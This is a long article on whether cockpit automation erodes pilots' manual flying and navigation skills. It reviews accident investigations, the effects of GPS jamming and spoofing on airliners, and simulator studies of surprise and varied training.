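Forgetting is a weaker explanation for the copilots' failure to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure, since both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months. In the simulator, the airspeed readings differed without any warnings. On the real flight, there were several alarms and a rapidly changing list of messages, but no alarm or message indicated that the airspeed was unreliable. The copilots noticed the loss of airspeed but did not connect it with what they had practised.

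Bainbridge predicted that people who are out of practice would make large, badly timed control movements, and the copilot who was flying moved the stick almost from one stop to the other. But a pilot who had never flown by hand at that altitude, or who was badly startled, might do the same. The investigators thought surprise could explain the first movements fairly well, but they had only tentative explanations for why the copilot kept raising the nose.

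Being out of the loop may therefore have played a part in the first seconds, but it is a less convincing explanation for the next four minutes. The engines and controls worked, so for most of the first minute the crew could have flown by setting a known pitch and thrust. The investigators thought that once the aircraft was deep in the stall, only an exceptionally decisive crew with a good grasp of the situation might have recovered.

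### Other crews who lost their airspeed

Accident reports usually include little about crews who faced the same problem and landed safely, but in this investigation BEA studied thirteen earlier cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s lost airspeed readings or received false ones in cruise. All thirteen crews kept the aircraft within its safe limits, although the stall warning sounded in nine cases. Most altitude changes were within about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents.

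None of those crews appears to have carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure either, and four did not correctly identify the problem. The copilots of Flight 447 were therefore quite typical in not applying the procedure, but their large, sustained climb was unusual. Airline training generally lacked high-altitude practice, so this gap cannot fully explain why this crew lost control when others did not.

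An A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to an accident in 2003. After at least two of its airspeed tubes iced up, both pilots made very large control movements, sometimes at the same time. The aircraft pitched up to 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times, but the pilots pushed the nose down firmly. The aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

Some crews in these cases coped with a failure that confused them, as most of the 747 pilots eventually did in the simulator. The cases do not give a success rate, because the investigators could study only events with enough data and the cases were fairly short.

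### A visual approach to San Francisco

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, was approaching San Francisco in clear weather with no failed instruments. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the pilots let the speed fall too low and hit a seawall just before the runway, killing three passengers.

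The controller had asked the crew to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and they reached that point much too high. To descend faster, the flying pilot chose an autopilot mode called flight level change. But the crew had set a target altitude above the aircraft, so the automation started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

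The last action put the automatic thrust into a mode called "hold", in which it no longer controlled the speed. The pilots could still have set the thrust by hand, but none of the three in the cockpit noticed the change.

At 500 feet, the aircraft was slightly above the correct path and at the correct speed of 137 knots. However, the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon an approach that was not stable at this height, but they continued. At about 200 feet they noticed that they were low and slow, but they did not begin to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

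The NTSB found that the probable cause was the mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, the poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to climb away. Its list of contributing factors included fatigue, inadequate supervision by the instructor in the other seat, and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not described well enough.

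The flying pilot also lacked adequate training in visual approaches. The pilot had a long career on other aircraft types, but according to the Flight Safety Foundation, this was the pilot's first attempt outside a simulator to land a 777 visually without the vertical guidance of a glide slope.

There is some reason to suspect skill decay as well. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides about the accident, says that Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible and that pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The slides also say the flying pilot was "experienced but lacked critical flying skills". That description fits a pilot who has lost the skills as well as one who never properly acquired them, and neither the slides nor the summary includes earlier test results that would show which was the case.

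Poor monitoring of airspeed also contributed to the accident, and the investigators attributed it to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. A pilot who believes the automatic thrust is holding the speed has less reason to check it. The Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle they were watching made a similar mistake about what the car would do.

The crew also had everything they needed to land without the automation. They could see the runway, lights beside it showed when they were too low, and the airspeed indicator and thrust levers worked. The lack of a fallback is therefore the easiest of the four explanations to reject.

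ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* lists the investigators' recommendations, which included more opportunities for manual flying, better training on the 777's automation, a review of its design and a new warning for low speed and height. The investigators evidently did not think that manual practice alone would prevent a similar accident.

### What the 92% figure counts

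Accident statistics seem to offer broader evidence than three crashes. The most quoted figure comes from a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry, which published a report on flight deck automation in 2013 and later updated it. ICAO's *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, a 2019 working paper presented by the United States, Canada, Peru and Trinidad and Tobago, cites the update's finding that a manual flying error caused or contributed to 92% of accidents worldwide related to flight path management between 2009 and 2016.

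Flight path management means controlling the aircraft's path and speed, whether by hand or through the automation. The 92% therefore applies only to a group of accidents in which the path or speed had gone wrong. A pilot is often flying by hand by the end of such a flight, so it is not very surprising that investigators found manual errors in most of these accidents.

A manual error may also come late in a chain of other problems. At San Francisco, the pilot handled the aircraft poorly, and the crew also had a poor understanding of the automatic thrust. The percentage alone does not measure how often an accident would still have happened if the pilot had been in better practice.

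To estimate how reliably pilots fly by hand when something goes wrong, researchers would also need to count the times they did it well. Suppose 46 of 50 accidents, or 92%, involved a manual error. That percentage would be the same however many times pilots had taken over successfully in the same period, but their failure rate would be about 4.4% with 1,000 successes and less than 1 in 20,000 with a million.

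Nobody seems to have this count. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded in its audit that the FAA was poorly placed to determine even how often airline pilots fly manually. The thirteen airspeed cases from the Air France investigation give a rare partial count, but only for one kind of failure.

Evidence of decline would also require a comparable figure from an earlier period, which the 2019 paper does not give. Even a rise in the percentage could mislead, as in this example with invented numbers.

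| Period | Flight-path accidents per 10 million flights | With a manual error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Later | 25 | 23 | 92% |

The share of accidents involving a manual error has risen by half, but the number of such accidents has fallen by more than 60%. Automation could produce this pattern by preventing other kinds of accident more effectively than it prevents these.

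Airline accident rates fell over the decades in which automation spread. According to the ICAO paper, automation has made flying safer. Better engines, terrain warnings, air traffic control and training also contributed. The fall in accident rates makes it hard to argue that any loss of skill has outweighed the benefits of automation.

A falling accident rate does not show that pilots have kept their skills. Suppose automation cuts emergency takeovers by pilots from 10,000 to 1,000, while the chance of a pilot failing each time doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Accidents would still fall from ten to two. A high share of manual errors can likewise occur when skills are stable.

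Many people who quote the 2019 paper make stronger claims than it does. According to its summary, automation is probably reducing practice and "potentially" degrading manual skills. The paper also links manual errors with inadequate training, so it is unclear whether the pilots had lost a skill or had never been taught it properly.

### Drivers who followed the machine

Investigators of road accidents involving automation face the same questions, but they usually know less about the driver's earlier abilities. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) covers 158 serious incidents linked to navigation devices, drawn from detailed news reports. Missing information about the road, such as its surface, contributed to more than 24% of them.

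In those cases the map was at least partly at fault. Drivers may still be able to see that a paved road has turned into a dirt track, but they might keep going because they are inattentive, trust the device or have no other way to find the route. Continuing down the track is therefore weak evidence that they have lost navigation skills.

News outlets also favour strange and deadly incidents. Their reports cannot show how often navigation devices lead people into danger, how many drivers notice a bad instruction and ignore it, or how many people used to get lost or stranded with paper maps.

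Official investigations of assisted-driving crashes focus more on attention. In 2018, a Tesla using the Autopilot system steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had probably been distracted by a phone game and did not brake or steer away. Veitch and colleagues quote the board's conclusion that "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" had made it easier for the driver to become complacent and inattentive.

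The car's automation failed first, and the driver did not correct it, although the steering wheel and brakes were usable. Nothing in these findings suggests that the driver had forgotten how to steer, and a highly skilled driver who was looking at a phone could have crashed in the same way. A crash would be better evidence of skill decay if an experienced driver saw the danger in time, understood that the car would not respond, and then steered or braked badly.

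## What happens when aircraft lose satellite navigation

The Cali crew could have gone back to radio beacons when their computer confused them, but they never did. Airline crews now face a similar choice far more often because jamming and spoofing of satellite signals have increased since early 2022. This interference has become an unplanned test of whether pilots can manage without their main navigation aid. Nearly all flights get through it safely, but on most of them the aircraft's other systems take over much of the work, so the test is easier than the one in which 747 pilots had to find their own way by VOR.

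### How often aircraft lose the signal

IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data recorded by aircraft in a programme with more than 300 operators.

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate of signal loss doubled in four years but hardly rose in 2025, although late data could still raise that year's figure. In total, the aircraft recorded about 1.5 million losses in 30.7 million flights. A single flight can lose its signal several times, so the share of flights affected may be lower than one in 20. Solar storms can also cause losses.

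The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) ranks regions of airspace by the share of aircraft that broadcast a poor-quality position. In the 30 days to 25 November 2026, Ankara ranked first of 49 regions, followed by Yangon, Lahore, Sofia and Bucharest. The list also included Helsinki, Delhi, Khartoum and Khabarovsk. EASA looks for spoofing by checking whether an aircraft appears to have jumped between two positions at an impossible speed, and it marked ten regions for such jumps.

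Spoofing is harder to count. EASA recorded about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an Aviation Week article. The summary also includes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000 a year. Slides from an ICAO workshop (2026) suggest a smaller gap, with pilots reporting 2.6% to 8.1% of detected interference. The true number would then be roughly 12 to 38 times the number reported.

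EASA lets airlines leave jamming unreported if it had no effect on safety, because so many reports were arriving and most added nothing new. The reports that reach the authorities therefore overrepresent encounters that went badly.

### A flight through jamming

When an airliner bound for Helsinki flies into a jammed area over the Baltic, its receivers lose the satellite signals, and the crew usually notices at once. The flight management computer stops using GPS and works out the position from the inertial system and any DME and VOR stations in range. The autopilot can normally keep flying the stored route.

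An aircraft that loses satellite navigation may also lose terrain warnings and ADS-B, the system that broadcasts its position to controllers and other aircraft, according to EASA's safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026).

The inertial position also becomes less accurate over time. If it drifts by one nautical mile an hour, a rate assumed here for illustration, it will be three miles out after three hours. That error matters little in the middle of an ocean, but it is far too large for finding a runway in cloud.

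A VOR and a DME at the same site can correct the aircraft's estimated position. Suppose the VOR shows that the aircraft is on a bearing of 60 degrees from the station, and the DME shows a distance of 40 nautical miles. The bearing puts the aircraft on a line running out from the station, and the distance puts it on a circle around the station. The line and the circle cross at one point, 34.6 nautical miles east of the station (40 × sin 60°) and 20 nautical miles north of it (40 × cos 60°), where north is magnetic north because VORs measure bearings from it.

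This fix has errors of its own. DME measures the slanting distance up to the aircraft, so at 35,000 feet the distance over the ground is about 0.4 miles shorter. A two-degree bearing error would move the position sideways by 1.4 miles. The fix is still accurate enough to reveal a three-mile inertial error.

A modern airliner's computer can do this geometry by itself. The crew's main jobs are to check that the answer makes sense, confirm that the beacons they need are working, and tell the controller. A controller with radar that doesn't depend on satellite signals can confirm the aircraft's position and give the crew headings to fly, known as vectors. At Helsinki the crew can then land with the instrument landing system, which doesn't use satellites.

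GPS may not come back as soon as the aircraft leaves the jammed area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

### A flight through spoofing

Spoofing is harder to recognise than jamming because the receivers seem to be working. According to EASA, no cockpit alert shows the crew which kind of interference they are facing.

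Suppose another airliner is crossing the Black Sea at a true airspeed of 450 knots into a 30-knot headwind, so its ground speed should be 420 knots. If a false signal places the aircraft at a fixed point 100 miles away, its position on the map jumps and the GPS ground speed drops to zero, while the airspeed indicator still shows its normal reading. Comparing the two speeds gives the crew a strong clue that the GPS signal is false. A signal that moves the position gradually would be harder to spot.

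If the flight management computer accepts the false position, the autopilot may try to correct an apparent deviation by turning an aircraft that is already on its route. The aircraft's clock can also be wrong, which can disrupt fuel calculations and cause onboard equipment to discard text messages from controllers. EASA's bulletin now includes a standard phrase for asking a controller the time.

The inertial system may not be a reliable backup either, because some aircraft blend its position with GPS. Suppose a false signal has pulled the blended position 60 miles off by the time the crew rejects GPS. After three more hours of drift at one mile an hour, the position could be 57 to 63 miles off, mostly because of the false signal. The crew needs a beacon or a controller to find the error.

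The most alarming effect is on the terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground. False data can set off a "PULL UP" alarm even in cruise. EASA reports that some crews responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with controllers. This alarm takes priority over warnings about other aircraft, so a crew climbing in response to a false alarm could miss one of those warnings. The system can also fail to warn of real high ground ahead. Crews who have heard several false alarms may hesitate at a genuine one, when they may have only seconds to react, as at Cali.

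The effects can outlast the spoofing by hours. ICAO presented an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that had received false signals over the Black Sea. About 74% were broadcasting a good position again once they left the area. About 10% were still broadcasting the lowest grade of position quality when they reached oceanic airspace, where there are no beacons to correct an inertial position.

### How crews have coped

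Airlines near the affected areas treat jamming as fairly routine. Finnair's pilots often encounter it, and the airline has said that they know how to recognise it and have other navigation systems to use. EASA states in its description of a European action plan that aircraft can operate safely without satellite navigation. In its July 2026 bulletin, it did not class interference as an unsafe condition that would justify mandatory action.

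Crews are more worried. OPSGROUP (2024), a membership organisation for pilots, dispatchers and controllers, received almost 2,000 survey responses from flight crew. About 70% rated their concern about the effect of spoofing on safety as very high or extreme, and 91% rated it at least moderate. People who had had a bad encounter were probably more likely to respond. The survey also measured worry rather than navigation skill, and even a pilot with excellent radio navigation skills would have good reason to worry about false terrain alarms.

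Interference with satellite navigation has caused serious problems on some flights. The Wall Street Journal (2024) describes an Airbus A320 crew who, after leaving Cyprus, reported a "severe map shift" and the failure of a separate navigation system. In the same month, a Boeing 787 crew abandoned two landings, one of them 50 feet above the ground, after a lost GPS signal set off a series of instrument problems. When interference affected Dallas Fort Worth airport in October 2022, some aircraft went off course and one came too close to another on final approach.

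It is hard to tell from these accounts how well the pilots performed. Climbing away at 50 feet may have been the right decision. The crews whose aircraft strayed at Dallas may have been unable to navigate any other way, or they may not yet have noticed that anything was wrong. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA's online community, points out that crews may not know at first whether they have a fault on their own aircraft or interference across the area. Franklin also warns that they may concentrate on the technical problem and lose track of the flight itself, much as the Cali crew did.

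Reports of GPS interference to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System have increased too, though many of the events happened outside the United States. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), counted five published reports from 2019, four from 2020, 50 from 2024 and 40 from 2025. These reports are voluntary, and their numbers are tiny next to IATA's 1.5 million recorded losses.

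The good safety record is also weak evidence that pilots have kept their conventional navigation skills. Unlike the 747 pilots in the simulator, crews who lose satellite navigation usually still have the flight management computer, which has lost only one of its sources, and controllers often give them headings. A pilot could handle dozens of these losses without ever tuning a VOR and flying to it unaided.

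### When there is nothing to fall back on

In late April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back to Helsinki because GPS interference prevented them from making the approach. At the time, every instrument approach at Tartu needed a satellite signal. Finnair suspended the route for about a month while the airport introduced an approach that did not need GPS.

Even pilots who navigated by VOR every day would have had to turn back, because the equipment they needed on the ground was missing and no training could have made up for it. Turning back was also good judgement, so a cancelled or diverted flight should not count as a failure of skill.

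Other airports have the same weakness. EASA asks national authorities to assess airports that have only satellite-based procedures and to make sure that crews can easily find information on suitable alternatives. It also asks them to keep instrument landing systems, DMEs and VORs working. IATA wants governments to consider interference before they remove more of their older beacons. In 2024, OPSGROUP's working group on spoofing also warned that heavy reliance on GPS made it very important to keep enough beacons.

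Closing a navigation beacon deprives every passing crew, however skilled, of a backup for satellite navigation. It also leaves crews with one less place to practise, which over time could weaken the skills they need to use the remaining beacons.

The aircraft itself may also lack a working backup. Airlines may normally fly for a limited time with certain equipment out of order. EASA advises them not to start a flight into an affected area if a system that backs up satellite navigation has failed, except for a single flight to a place where engineers can repair it.

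### The air ambulance crash in New Mexico

Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, a Beechcraft King Air flying from Roswell to Ruidoso hit the Capitan Mountains in New Mexico, killing the two pilots and two flight nurses on board. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* confirms that the US military was jamming GPS in the area during the flight and that the crew reported losing GPS, but it does not give a cause of the crash.

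| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | The controller tells the crew that they are 1,000 feet too high. The pilot reports the loss of GPS and asks for a heading |
| 00:00 to 00:02 | The pilot asks for a satellite-based approach. The controller turns the aircraft north, and the pilot then asks for the instrument landing system because GPS is lost |
| About 00:05 | A supervisor asks the military to stop jamming |
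| 00:08 | About 31 miles northeast of the airport, the crew reports seeing Ruidoso, and the controller clears them for a visual approach |
| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military that it can resume jamming |
| 00:15 | The aircraft hits the mountains at about 9,950 feet |

The jamming seems to have stopped for a few minutes around the time the crew chose a visual approach. The aircraft's position broadcasts returned to their normal rate at 00:07 and became sparse again at 00:10. The pilots had reported the town in sight, but mountains rising to 10,201 feet lay between them and the airport. The sky was clear and there was no moon, so they may have seen the lights of Ruidoso but not the high ground in front of them.

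The NTSB does not state whether GPS was working in the cockpit during the last five minutes, whether the pilots were relying on it, or whether they had a terrain warning. Its report also doesn't cover their training or recent practice. Skill decay, inattention, a false reading and an ordinary misjudgement in the dark therefore all remain possible.

The alternatives to GPS were limited. The airport had an instrument landing system, but its automated weather broadcast was out of service. AOPA points out that without a local altimeter setting, neither instrument approach was authorised. The crew's briefing included notices about both the weather equipment and the jamming.

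The aircraft might have taken a similar path north, to the far side of the mountains, even without the GPS jamming. The controller had already directed it there when the pilot was still asking for the satellite approach, and according to AOPA both approaches started from the same point.

Some accounts have gone further than the investigators. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) cites the NTSB report as confirming that jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation, but the quoted phrase does not appear in the report. Representative Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico wrote after an NTSB briefing that military technology "definitely had a role to play in the flight path". In August, Stars and Stripes (2026) quoted the NTSB as saying it had "not yet determined the probable cause or any contributing factors".

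Three other crews reported losing GPS that night. One had trouble identifying a ground beacon the controller had directed it to and needed extra help, which was the clearest sign of difficulty with conventional navigation. The pilots may have been out of practice, but the beacon could also have been out of range or their receiver faulty.

### The Azerbaijan Airlines crash

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 lost the use of both GPS receivers while flying from Baku to Grozny, in Russia. It later crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. The Kazakh Transport Ministry's preliminary accident report, *Предварительный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия*, describes in unusual detail how the crew worked without satellite navigation.

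The pilots reported the loss and asked for vectors to an approach using an NDB, a beacon that shows only the direction to the station. At about 13,000 feet, a terrain alarm sounded. Seconds later, the flight recorder registered a clock shift of 4 minutes 32 seconds. Flightradar24's *Azerbaijan Airlines E190 crashes near Aktau* reports that the aircraft probably sent wrong positions over the next few minutes. EASA lists false alarms, clock shifts and wrong positions as symptoms of spoofing.

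An NDB gives no distance, so the pilots asked the tower how far away they were. They abandoned the first approach because it was unstable. When they asked for vectors again, the controller asked them to confirm that they wanted a satellite approach. The crew replied that they had lost both GPS receivers, but the controller still told them to expect a satellite approach, and they had to explain again.

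A few minutes later the controller could no longer see the aircraft on the display. The pilots estimated that they were 30 miles from the airport but warned that this might be wrong. When they asked which heading to hold, the controller answered with the weather, which included solid cloud down to 240 metres. The crew's request for an approach that did not need satellites was sensible, and many of their difficulties came from the poor help they received.

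After a second failed approach, the crew decided to return to Baku. The aircraft was receiving neither GPS signals nor DME distances as it climbed, but the flight recorder showed no other failures. FlightGlobal reports that the cockpit recorder then picked up two bangs about 25 seconds apart, and that the aircraft lost pressure in all three hydraulic systems. The pilots crossed the Caspian Sea steering mainly with engine thrust.

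A year later, the Kazakh Transport Ministry's interim statement, *Промежуточное сообщение о ходе расследования авиационного происшествия* (2025), provisionally attributed the damage to fragments from a warhead, but investigators could not establish where the fragments came from. They were still analysing data from the GPS units and had not reached a final conclusion about the cause. The statement does not link the loss of GPS to the crash, identify anyone responsible for interference, or criticise the pilots' navigation. According to TASS, the preliminary report recommended assessing the risks of flying to regions with recorded GPS losses but did not explain why.

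The loss of GPS may still have mattered indirectly. More than half an hour passed between the crew's first call to the Grozny tower and the first bang. With a working satellite approach, they might have landed before then, although the low cloud could have prevented a landing that way too.

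## Training that keeps pilots able to fly and navigate unaided

The pilots at Grozny had to choose a different approach, estimate their position and keep explaining to the controller what they had lost. Ordinary flights through jamming give crews little practice at these tasks, so airlines have to provide that practice deliberately. In the most useful experiment so far, pilots handled a surprise much better after varied, unannounced practice than after repeating a known exercise. The evidence for most other remedies, including more manual flying with passengers aboard, is indirect.

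### The same emergency with and without notice

In a study published in 2013, Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, nine of them captains, in a simulator. The emergencies were a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear, an abrupt change of wind that is most dangerous near the ground. The pilots faced them first the way airlines rehearse them, then without warning and in unfamiliar circumstances.

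All 18 pilots responded correctly to every rehearsed emergency but often struggled or made critical errors in the unfamiliar versions, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Kinney's thesis, *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise* (2018), adds that some could not recognise what was happening. They also responded more slowly when surprised, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*.

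The pilots made these errors because they had difficulty recognising an emergency that did not begin in the usual way. Skill decay is a poor explanation, because they had just carried out the same procedures correctly. Geven said that people have to learn to recognise such emergencies, and a drill that always starts with the same cue gives them no chance to. A study for EASA warned that surprise can also lead pilots to abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

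Kinney points out some weaknesses in the experiment. The researchers told the pilots that their personal skills were not being tested, which may have affected how hard they tried. The second pilot acted only on request, whereas in a real emergency the two would share the work. These conditions presumably applied to both versions of each emergency, so they can't easily explain the whole difference, though the lack of help would affect a confused pilot more than a confident one.

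Airlines can't solve the problem just by adding more drills. In an FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argued that modern aircraft can get into too many states for checklists to cover. Experience may not fill the gap either. Kinney summarises McKinney and Davis's study of US Air Force accident reports, in which pilots with more flight hours coped better with emergencies they had fully practised, but not with those that contained something new.

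### Stalls that pilots did not expect

Kinney also describes a 2014 experiment in which Schroeder and colleagues trained pilots to recover from stalls at high and low altitude. On their first attempt, 73% followed the procedure correctly at both altitudes, and the researchers kept training the others until they were proficient. The pilots then flew an approach, expecting to take manual control at 480 feet. A strong tailwind caused a stall at 2,100 feet, and only 22% applied the correct procedure. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, which seems to describe the same test, reports that fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped.

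None of the pilots flew the tailwind stall expecting it, so some of the drop from 73% to 22% could be because that stall was harder. *The effect of surprise on upset recovery performance* made a more direct comparison. Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall both when they expected it and when they did not, and had significantly more trouble following the procedure when surprised.

The effect was smaller than in the 2014 experiment. According to Kinney, about three-quarters of the surprised pilots still followed the procedure and recovered without losing much height or flying too fast. The researchers had also distracted the surprised pilots just before the stall, for instance by asking them to rate how sick they felt, so surprise may not have caused all the difference.

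### Varied practice against repetition

Simulator sessions become predictable because many airlines have a limited number of scenarios and pilots tell each other what is in them, according to TU Delft's *Unpredictable training better prepares pilots for emergencies*. The article describes the work of Annemarie Landman, who led a 2018 experiment on whether more varied sessions would help.

Landman and colleagues divided 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random. They flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft whose handling was largely unfamiliar to the pilots. Both groups made 14 short practice runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. Pilots in the predictable group knew what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each exercise several times before moving on. Pilots in the varied group knew only that something would go wrong. The type of failure, its timing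 and the wind kept changing, and the pilots heard what had failed and how to respond only after their first attempt.

In the final test, the right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The stronger left engine then tended to turn and roll the aircraft, and below about 80 knots the remaining controls could not counter these movements. Adding power, a natural response to low speed, made the turning and rolling worse. A pilot who understood the problem could land by keeping the speed up or by using less power and descending more steeply.

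| Result of the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |

If the type of practice made no difference, a gap this large in successful landings would occur by chance only about once in 180 experiments. The size of the benefit is much less certain because each group had only ten pilots. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of a successful landing runs from about 55% to almost 100% after varied practice, and from 3% to 56% after predictable practice.

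The benefit did not clearly extend to another surprise test, in which the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a fault that neither group had practised. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, without making them better at handling surprises in general. An airline would therefore need to vary its training on each important kind of failure.

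During practice, the varied group took longer to work out what had failed, especially when it was the rudder. An instructor who judged the two courses by how smoothly practice went might have picked the less effective one. Practice took only about half an hour and the test followed soon after, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

In *Effects of Performance Pressure on Learning During Recurrent Pilot Training*, Sepulcri, van Paassen and colleagues (2025) taught 17 airline-qualified pilots to use a new autopilot system and deliberately put some of them under pressure. The pilots under pressure were more anxious, but the pressure had no significant effect on how they behaved in training or performed in a later test. With so few pilots, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

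Some airlines also teach pilots a short routine for recovering from surprise. *Recovery from startle and surprise* reports the views of 239 airline pilots on one such routine, the "Reset Method", which they used on real flights. The pilots generally felt that it reduced stress and prepared them mentally, but some had skipped it because they felt an urge to act quickly. These opinions are weaker evidence than a measured improvement in their flying would be.

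### Manual flying on ordinary flights

Hand-flying a quiet approach gives pilots practice in controlling the aircraft's path and speed, and in scanning instruments if the flight director is off. The main evidence that this maintains their skills comes from the Airbus and Boeing 737 studies, in which pilots with more recent practice did better on some measures. No one seems to have randomly assigned airline pilots to fly more or less by hand and then tested them.

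The FAA has encouraged manual flying since at least 2017. A safety alert from that year, quoted in a questionnaire that MITRE prepared for airlines, advised airlines to encourage it "when conditions permit". This included flying whole departures and arrivals manually from time to time, and potentially an entire flight "if/when practicable and permissible".

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (advisory circular AC 120-123, 2022) repeats this advice without those two qualifications, though it still tells crews to consider the weather, traffic, time of day and their own condition. The 2017 alert advised airlines to "allow" pilots to fly by hand with different combinations of automation, and the circular changed this to "allow and encourage". The United States also presented a draft of the circular to other countries at ICAO's assembly, in *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*.

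The circular advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is sensible, because none of the studies shows how much practice is enough. A tired pilot could also turn off the autopilot on a bad night just to meet the quota.

The US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, wants pilots to keep flying by hand throughout their careers. Its first vice president, the Boeing 787 captain Wendy Morse, told an industry forum that pilots should "go back to our roots", according to Flying magazine. The union is also campaigning against single-pilot airliners, so it has another reason to stress the value of pilots' skills. Leonidov proposes a fuller programme that combines manual flying on ordinary flights with regular simulator exercises, but has not tested it in a trial.

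### Whether to practise with passengers aboard

The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious than the FAA about manual flying on ordinary flights. In its June 2025 bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, it accepted that continuous use of automation does not help maintain manual skills. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in their training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. But it noted that the FAA's circular allows for extensive manual flying in normal operations, and said airlines should first carefully assess the conditions in which pilots may practise.

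Neither document is binding. The FAA offers its circular as one acceptable way to meet mandatory training rules. EASA judged that the problem did not justify a mandatory safety directive.

The two regulators list many of the same factors, including weather, traffic and the crew's experience. They differ mainly over who decides when pilots may fly by hand. EASA wants the airline to set out the conditions and procedures in its manual, while the FAA wants the captain to decide case by case and warns airlines against sweeping rules such as never flying by hand at night.

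The FAA's strongest point is that real flights vary in ways that a set simulator exercise does not. The agency expects this variety to keep improving pilots' skills. A pilot who practises manual flying on a calm day can also turn the autopilot back on if the approach starts to go wrong, which may not be possible after a failure. Airline policy may also affect pilots' confidence. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Kathy Abbott of the FAA has said that rules favouring automation can suggest to pilots that the airline doesn't trust their flying.

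EASA's best argument is that practice carries its own risk. Automation generally makes flying more precise and leaves both pilots more attention for monitoring, so turning it off removes some protection from a flight that had no problem. The risk remains even in good weather, since the Asiana crew let their speed fall on a clear day in San Francisco. Some airspace procedures also require the autopilot's precision.

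The safety benefit of hand-flying practice could be close to its added risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an airline's pilots hand-fly 100,000 extra approaches a year for practice, and each adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious incident. That would cause about one extra incident a year. Suppose also that the airline has 20 difficult automation failures a year, and that practice cuts the chance of a serious incident in each from 10% to 4%. That would prevent 1.2 incidents a year, slightly more than the practice would cause. If the added risk were 2 in 100,000, the practice would do more harm than good.

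Choosing quiet airports and good weather should reduce the risk of practice, but it might also reduce what pilots learn. No one seems to have measured either effect. An airline could start practice in conditions where mistakes are easy to correct and gradually move to harder ones, which would be consistent with both regulators' advice.

### How flight data monitoring discourages practice

Pilots who fear a flag on their record have a reason to avoid practicing manual flight, since it risks a flag every time and leaving the autopilot on is unlikely to trigger one. Yet most participants in the airline survey saw value in practice on ordinary flights, according to Halldale.

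EASA asks airlines to monitor how manual flying affects the number, size and pattern of deviations, and to adjust their policies accordingly. More manual flying will almost certainly produce more small deviations, even if it makes pilots better, so airlines should look at the rate per hand-flown approach and use minor deviations to plan training. If they react to the total number instead, they could end up stopping manual practice.

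### Raw data sessions in the simulator

Simulators let pilots practise raw data flying without risk to passengers, and an instructor can simulate an engine failure or reduce the visibility at any moment. Pilots practise instrument scanning as well as control in these sessions. In the older studies of forgetting, people who had once been proficient regained their skills fairly quickly, which suggests that short refreshers can work.

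Refresher training has to continue, however. In an experiment described in Gawron's review for MITRE, students practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. Those who practised for eight hours did better at first, but after two years there was no difference between the groups. The students were not pilots, so the result only suggests that thorough initial training may not be enough for pilots.

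US rules already require airline training to include a good deal of manual flying. According to the FAA, the required exercises are:

- slow flight, stalls and recovery from unusual positions
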